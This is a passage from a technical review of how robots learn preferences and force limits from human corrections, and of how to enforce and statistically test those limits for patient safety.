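Labelling every correction as good is also risky. In *Q-OIL*, eight people supervised simulated robots in three tasks, and their takeovers were worse than their own demonstrations. Some people used a different strategy from the one the robot was learning, such as grasping an object from the other side. *ROVE* (2026) describes hesitant, inefficient and even wrong takeovers of humanoid robots, which are harder to control.

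*BEE* (2026) presents a method that predicts how a person would correct each movement and keeps the robot close to that prediction in the directions where people correct consistently. *BEE* calls this a constraint, but it limits how far the policy may depart from people's corrections, not what the robot may do to its surroundings.

#### A direct test of transfer

In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) gave a robot model five to eight such corrections in each of three simulated kitchen tasks. Further training on these corrections improved success by 40 per cent in the situations where people had given them, but the improvement did not carry over to other object positions or unseen scenes.

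Their own method leaves the policy unchanged and stores each correction as a "gated cost":

$$C = \text{gate} \times \big(\text{correction cost} + \lambda \times \text{task cost}\big)$$

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight given to task progress. If someone says "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate", the gate might switch to 1 as the mug nears the plate, and the correction cost would grow with the mug's tilt.

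A model that interprets images and text writes this cost as a short program, using the person's remark and a recording of the takeover. The model revises the program if it doesn't rate what the robot did before the takeover as worse than what the person did. In a new scene, the model finds the same objects, and the robot chooses the movement with the lowest predicted cost from those the policy proposes.

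In a task with a mug and a coffee machine, this method succeeded in 84 per cent of test scenes after eight corrections. Training the policy on more corrections than that gave a success rate of only 28 per cent. A real robot arm using the method completed an average of 61.0 per cent of the stages of its tasks, compared with 35.1 per cent for the next-best method. However, when only the object positions changed, the method's lead over the uncorrected policy was not significant.

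They also used a single correction to teach the robot not to hit the machine's steam handle. When they then steered it towards the handle in ten new scenes, it avoided the handle every time. With only ten trials, the true failure rate could still be about one in four.

The other policy learned from the takeovers without the explanations that gated costs used, so some of the advantage of gated costs may come from the explanations and not from the way the robot stores the correction. In simulation, the robot also predicted the results of its movements with the simulator's own physics, which no real robot can do.

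A gated cost doesn't forbid any movement either, so if every movement the policy proposes would hit the handle, the robot still carries out the least bad one. Gated costs also don't represent contact force or properties the cameras can't see, which could include whether a cup is full.

### New tasks and new people

Most of these experiments moved objects or changed the room, and the evidence about new tasks comes mainly from large models. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested a model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than their earlier models did. With step-by-step coaching, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it had not been trained to do. It also folded a T-shirt about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts, using a type of robot for which the training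 data included no laundry.

Takeovers were only one part of its training data, alongside demonstrations, failed attempts, videos of people and material from the web. The results therefore show that a large model can handle new tasks, but not that a correction given in one task carries over to another. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It finds that practising many tasks can improve performance on tasks the robot did not practise, though the improvement comes from practice rather than from a person's corrections.

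Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, pooled experience from 16 two-armed robots. One shared policy learned from the robots' own attempts and occasional takeovers. It succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts on average across eight tasks, all of which it had practised. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so it carried even less information about limits than the reward Amin and colleagues used.

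The evidence is weakest for new people. Wang and Fitzgerald's value functions worked for people whose corrections were not in the training data, but all of those people wanted the same thing. Tung and colleagues also gave everyone the same preferences. When Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let people choose their own, six of the twelve agreed on how sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and the other six had five different views. People differ at least as much in how much force they find comfortable.

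Pooling everyone's corrections can hide such differences. Ai and colleagues warn that a model trained on mixed strategies without labels averages them and behaves poorly. Their labels record the speed and quality of each attempt and whether the robot made a mistake, but not whose wishes the robot followed. If half the supervisors let the arm pass 10 centimetres from their faces and the other half wanted 40, a policy that averaged the two distances would pass at 25, which is too close for those who wanted 40.

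A reward weight averaged over earlier users may be a reasonable starting point for a new user, because a slightly wrong preference does little harm and the user can correct it. A limit needs a more cautious start. If earlier users wanted the arm to stay 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres away, the robot should begin at 40 with a new user and come closer only when they show that they accept it.

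## Making the robot keep to a learned limit and testing that it does

A robot can learn that a patient accepts at most 12 newtons on the abdomen and still press harder. Staying within the limit is a separate problem from learning it because a robot that uses impedance control sets the contact force only indirectly. It controls where the arm moves, and the force depends on how fast the arm arrives, how stiff it is and what it touches.

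### Finishing the task with too much force

Enforcing a limit is hard even when the robot doesn't have to learn it. In *Closed-Form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave simulated arms force caps of 5 and 10 newtons for inserting a peg, meshing gears and threading a nut. A planner trained without a cap completed 95 to 99 per cent of its runs, depending on the task, but completed fewer than 1 per cent without exceeding 5 newtons.

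They then added a gate that replaced the next command with one calculated to apply no force whenever the measured force rose above a threshold slightly below 5 newtons. In every test with a 5-newton cap, at least 632 of 640 runs still exceeded it. But the gate made the violations smaller or shorter, reducing the total excess (the force above the cap added up over time) by 71 to 97 per cent.

### Why a late reaction fails

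These robots choose a new command 15 times a second, or every 67 milliseconds. Suppose a robot arm's motors keep it moving at 100 millimetres per second as it presses on an abdomen that gives way by 1 millimetre per newton. The force then rises by 6.7 newtons between commands. A reading of 11 newtons is within the patient's limit of 12, but the force reaches 17.7 before the robot can respond. At 10 millimetres per second, it would reach only 11.7.

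Checking the force more often helps with soft contact but not with a hard collision. *Collision Detection and Reaction* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer et al., 2008) reports that hard impacts between a robot and a head last about 4 to 10 milliseconds, which is too short for the motors to reverse. *Safe Robot Reflexes* (Vorndamme, Melone et al., 2024) explains that a controller cannot reduce the force at the start of an impact, so the robot has to limit its speed beforehand. A fast reaction can help afterwards, when the arm keeps pressing or traps the person. The same paper adds that most real injuries happen then, and that simply stopping the arm can leave someone clamped.

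A simple calculation gives a safe speed for the initial impact. If the arm has an effective mass m and hits a body part that can't move away, all its energy of motion goes into compressing the tissue. With a tissue stiffness of k, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

For an arm of 4 kilograms and an abdomen with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, a limit of 12 newtons allows a speed of up to 0.19 metres per second. The arm has to move more slowly if the motors keep pushing. A body part that can move away allows a higher speed, so *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) stresses the importance of estimating the person's effective mass well, as well as the robot's.

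*ContactRL* (2025) describes a safety filter that limits the arm's kinetic energy to keep contact force under 50 newtons. Such a filter works only for the stiffness its designer assumed, because an arm with the same energy produces twice the force when it hits something four times as stiff.

### Limiting the next command

The method of Bagci and colleagues works out which commands are acceptable before the arm moves. Along each direction, the force the controller will apply is approximately

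$$W = c + m a$$

where a is the command, between −1 and 1, and m is now how strongly the command affects the force. The offset c depends on the arm's position, its speed and its previous command. If the force in that direction may not exceed b, the command has to lie between (−b − c)/m and (b − c)/m.

If c is 1 newton, m is 4 and b is 2, commands from −0.75 to 0.25 are acceptable. If the planner outputs 0.8, which would apply 4.2 newtons, the robot carries out 0.25 instead. The acceptable range changes as the arm moves, so a fixed limit on commands would not be equivalent.

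The method also limits the approach speed. In calibration runs for the peg task, an extra 10 millimetres per second of speed could add about 2 newtons to the impact force. Bagci and colleagues allowed 2 newtons for impact, so the peg had to touch down at no more than about 9.9 millimetres per second. They also set aside 0.784 newtons for differences between the calculated and measured force.

They tested how much the speed limit mattered by removing it, with the cap at 5 newtons:

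| Peg insertion | Runs completed | Runs completed within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Speed limit removed for the test | 98.8% | 59.1% |
| Robot retrained without the speed limit | 99.2% | 56.0% |

Anyone who looked only at completed runs would have chosen the worst version.

It also matters whether the robot trains with the cap in place. A gear-meshing planner that had trained without the full method never exceeded the cap once the method was added, but it completed only 55.3 per cent of its runs, compared with 93.1 per cent for one that had trained with it. In the peg task, removing the method from a planner that relied on it raised the planner's total excess force to almost eight times that of one that had never had a cap. A robot should stop if its enforcement software fails, because its learned behaviour may be unsafe without that software.

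All these tests were run in simulation, where the method had access to the controller's exact settings. When it used typical settings instead, 155 of 1,920 peg runs exceeded the cap. The mathematical guarantee covers the force the controller calculates, but the force measured at the wrist stays within the cap only if the calibration is right. On a patient, the calibration would have to account for soft tissue and movement.

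Cao and Tang (2026) point out in *Toward Interaction Dynamics* that limiting only a correction to the motor command does not limit the total command. If a robot has several sources of motion, the designer has to apply the limit to their sum.

### Giving the policy the limit

The limit a robot learns from a person may change after every complaint, and the robot can't retrain each time. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, He and Deng (2026) trained a simulated arm to push a peg into a tilted hole under limits from 6.5 to 9 newtons. They compared a policy that received the current limit as an input with one that had the same training and the same penalties for excess force but did not receive the limit.

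Only the policy that received the limit as an input changed its behaviour to suit it. On a scale from −1 to 1, its command for how fast to advance rose by 0.282 for each extra newton allowed, compared with 0.0001 for the other policy. With the limit set at 6.5 newtons, it completed 36.9 per cent of runs within the limit, compared with 3.1 per cent for the other policy.

The overall results hardly showed this difference. Across all conditions, the policies completed 85.8 and 82.4 per cent of runs within the limit, and the gap was not significant. Even a policy that ignores the limit scores better when the limit is looser, because the same motion is then more likely to stay within it. To find out whether a robot uses a learned limit, a tester has to change the limit and check whether the motion changes too.

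Although the policy receives the force limit, He and Deng do not guarantee that it obeys the limit, and at 6.5 newtons it did not obey it in most runs. If a limit protects a person, a robot would need both a policy that adapts to the limit and a separate mechanism that enforces it.

### Measuring three things separately

A robot can break a limit even when its weight error (the gap between its learned reward weights and the true ones) and its regret are both small.

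Suppose a patient values speed at 1 point per second, dislikes force at 0.10 points per newton and accepts at most 12 newtons. The robot can wipe their arm firmly in 9.7 seconds with 13 newtons, or gently in 10 seconds with 11. By the patient's weights, the firm wipe scores −11.0 and the gentle one −11.1. Two robots each give ten wipes:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weight on force | 0.11 | 0.20 |
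| Learned limit | None | 12 N |
| Wipe it chooses | Firm | Gentle |
| Weight error | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Regret per wipe | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wipes over the limit | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Robot A does better on weight error and regret, but it hurts the patient every time. If it were compared only with acceptable wipes, its regret would be −0.1, because breaking the limit earns it more reward than the best acceptable wipe. Regret therefore can't replace a count of violations.

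The tester also has to define a violation in advance, and the same motion could pass under one definition and fail under another. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026) counts one only after three consecutive readings above 30 newtons, to filter out sensor noise. Bagci and colleagues count a single reading, but they smooth the signal and sample it 15 times a second, so a very brief peak might not register. He and Deng check the force at every step of the simulation, but only along the direction of insertion.

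Counting readings instead of runs can make violations look rare. In *PAC-ACT* (2026), the robot model π0.5 produced forces above 60 newtons in 5.1 per cent of readings, but 88 per cent of its runs had at least one such reading. The share of wipes that ever exceed the limit, the highest force and how long the excess lasts matter more to a patient than the share of readings.

### A test for new contexts and people

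A test of a robot that learns limits from corrections could go as follows:

1. **Establish the right answer.** Give participants a goal to teach, so that the tester knows the true weights. For a force limit, measure each person's comfort threshold separately with a slow press that they can stop.
2. **Teach the robot in some contexts and test it in others.** Keep back some objects, rooms and body positions, and change several things at once in part of the test.
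3. **Keep back some people.** Test the robot's starting behaviour on people who contributed no training data, then let each of them correct it and test it again.
4. **Change the limit.** Check that the robot becomes gentler when the limit falls.
5. **Report weight error, regret and violations separately,** for each person and context as well as on average.

He and Deng's results show why the combinations in the second step matter. Their policy completed 94.8 per cent of runs within the limit when the contact was softer than in training, 32.5 per cent when it was stiffer, and none when they combined several changes.

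### How many trials are enough

If a robot breaks a limit with probability p on each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

*Physical AI* (2026) gives this formula and the approximation 3/n.

| Trials or people, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
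|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 1 per cent violation rate may be too high. A robot that touches patients 20 times a day could then break a limit every five days on average.

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses a more general formula that also covers tests with violations. One violation in 300 trials raises the bound to 1.6 per cent, and bringing it below 1 per cent would take 473 trials with only one violation. The tester should choose the number of trials beforehand, because continuing until the result looks good makes the bound unreliable.

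The trials also have to be independent, but *Physical AI* warns that shared equipment, operators or continuous operation can link them. If ten people each receive 30 wipes, someone with a low comfort threshold may find all 30 too hard. In the extreme case, all of a person's wipes have the same result, so the study has ten independent results instead of 300, and the bound is 26 per cent.

Bagci and colleagues recorded no violations in 1,920 runs of each task, but those runs came from only three trained versions of the robot. The results are strong evidence about those three versions in that simulator, but much weaker evidence about a newly trained version. In their own study, He and Deng treat the five training runs, not the thousands of test runs, as the independent samples.

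### What the field's user studies can show

User studies of learning from corrections often have 8 to 15 participants. *BlenDAgger* (2026), for example, recruited 15 people and analysed results from 14. Studies of people and robots in shared workspaces are similar in size. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) found an average of about 21 participants per study, after excluding four unusually large samples, and an average participant age of 27.

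Such small studies can show large average differences, especially when each person tries both methods. For example, the finding that people push less when a robot remembers their corrections is credible. But they can't show that a serious problem is rare. If none of eight people complains about a robot's touch, as many as 31 per cent of similar people might still do so. A problem that affects one person in ten would go unnoticed in 43 per cent of eight-person studies.

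The bound also applies only to people like those in the study, and many participants come from universities. Jin and colleagues recruited 17 volunteers from an engineering college, only five of whom had no background in robotics or a related field. Mehta and Losey's 15 participants came from the campus community and had an average age of 25. Even the unusually large study that Wang and colleagues drew on recruited its 120 participants from a university community.

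*Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) found the same pattern in 827 studies from a leading conference on human-robot interaction. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Only 270 reported education clearly, and 239 of those had highly educated participants. Testing with more students would narrow the statistical bound but wouldn't show how the robot behaves with a frail patient who can't push its arm away.

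It is more practical to split the testing between an instrumented dummy and people who would use the robot. The dummy can take hundreds of presses, enough to test whether the robot stays under a given force. The people can then show whether that force is comfortable and whether the robot interprets their corrections correctly. Neither test can cover everything that happens in a home or hospital, so the robot should keep recording problems during use.

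### Signs of failure during use

Several patterns in the robot's records would suggest that it has learned the wrong thing or isn't keeping to what it learned:

| What happens | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Someone keeps correcting the same thing | The robot has no feature for it, or learns too slowly |
| Corrections alternate between opposite directions | The robot overreacts, or the right behaviour depends on something it can't detect |
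| A learned limit settles at the edge of its allowed range | The person's real limit may lie outside the range |
| One person corrects or stops the robot far more than others | The robot may have learned other people's preferences |
| Corrections stop while contact force rises | The person may have given up, or may not feel the force |
| Measured force is often higher than calculated force | The calibration may no longer fit the robot, the tool or the person |
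| The robot often finds no command that satisfies all its limits | The path, the speed or the person's position may need to change |

A robot with a low learning rate may need three pushes before it changes its plan, so a third push is not always a sign of failure. If the person makes the same correction again after the plan should have changed, the robot should slow down and ask what they mean.

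The robot should not loosen a limit on its own in response to any of these signs. If the force is higher than expected, it should back away, return to a stricter limit and have someone check its sensors before it touches the person again.
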